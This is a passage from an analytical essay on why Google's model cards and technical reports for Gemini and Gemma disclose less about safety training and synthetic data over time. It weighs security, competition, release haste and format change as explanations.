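The argument is strongest for public web pages, because an attacker who knows which sites Google uses could try to change them. Outsiders can't edit queries that a model writes inside Google, but seeing the instructions for writing those queries, or the critic's rubric, might still help them find kinds of harm that the training overlooked. It is harder to see how knowing the number of examples would help them. Google gave no reason for withholding the size of its data or the languages in it.

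Security also doesn't explain the change over time very well. Google published its method for Gemini 1.0 when attackers were already a concern, and in 2025 it told Stanford which models generate its synthetic data. Google may have become more cautious about the steps in between, but it has not said so.

Competition could lead a company to publish less detail, either to stop rivals from copying its recipe or because it releases models too quickly to document them well. Nolan and Kahn report that the Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Google has not given commercial secrecy as a reason in its answers on data, so there is no direct evidence that this was the motive.

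The evidence for haste is somewhat better. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies are under more pressure than before to be fast and to be first. Bankston blamed a "competitive rush". The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro fits their view, as do similar complaints about other companies that spring. OpenAI had published its document on a research product weeks after the product's release, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. But Wachter and Bankston were judging from outside the companies, and the same article mentions another possible cause, a new American administration that wanted lighter regulation. Haste would also explain why a document was late better than why it left out a method Google had already described elsewhere.

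The change of format has the clearest evidence. Google describes its model cards as a place for "essential information". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares technical reports to academic papers and recommends the Gemini 2.5 report to readers who want more detail. Readers who have only a card should expect to learn less about methods. In May 2025 Google promised a technical report for each family of models, but its cards for Gemini 3 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash don't direct readers to one for the Gemini 3 series. They refer to one another and, for some severe risks, to a separate report.

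This is consistent with Google's statement about the Gemini 3 Pro card, because Google was comparing it with earlier cards. The card contains more about data sources than the 2.5 Pro card, but much less about safety training than the Gemini 2.5 technical report.

Format can't be the whole explanation, though, and Google chose the format itself. Gemma 4 has a full technical report, with pages on memory use, audio and architecture, but it contains less about safety data than Gemma 2's. The account of revised responses was already shorter in the Gemini 2.5 report, which had plenty of room for more detail.

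Faster releases may explain some of the cross-references. As of 5 November 2026, Google DeepMind listed 16 Gemini cards dated 2026 and ten dated 2025. This is only a rough measure of pace, because the dates show when Google last updated each card and the list includes image and audio models. The pace is clearer for the main Flash models, whose cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September, about three weeks apart. It would be hard to write a long report on each model at that rate, and natural to describe only what had changed. But the sharpest drop in the table came earlier, with the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which had no earlier Gemini 3 card to refer to.

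Each of these explanations could be true even if Google didn't change how it trains its models. The May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't mention synthetic data, but 39 days later Google published a technical report that describes using models to write adversarial prompts and help revise responses for the same model family. The Gemma 4 report's account of post-training doesn't mention synthetic data either, but Google's EU summary from the same month names the models that generated some of the synthetic data.

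In both cases a second document showed that Google was using synthetic data, though only the first case concerned safety training. Other methods appear in only one document. For example, the Gemini 1.0 team used different constitutions for different types of query, but no later document in the table mentions this practice. Google may have kept it, replaced it with the critic's rubrics or abandoned it.
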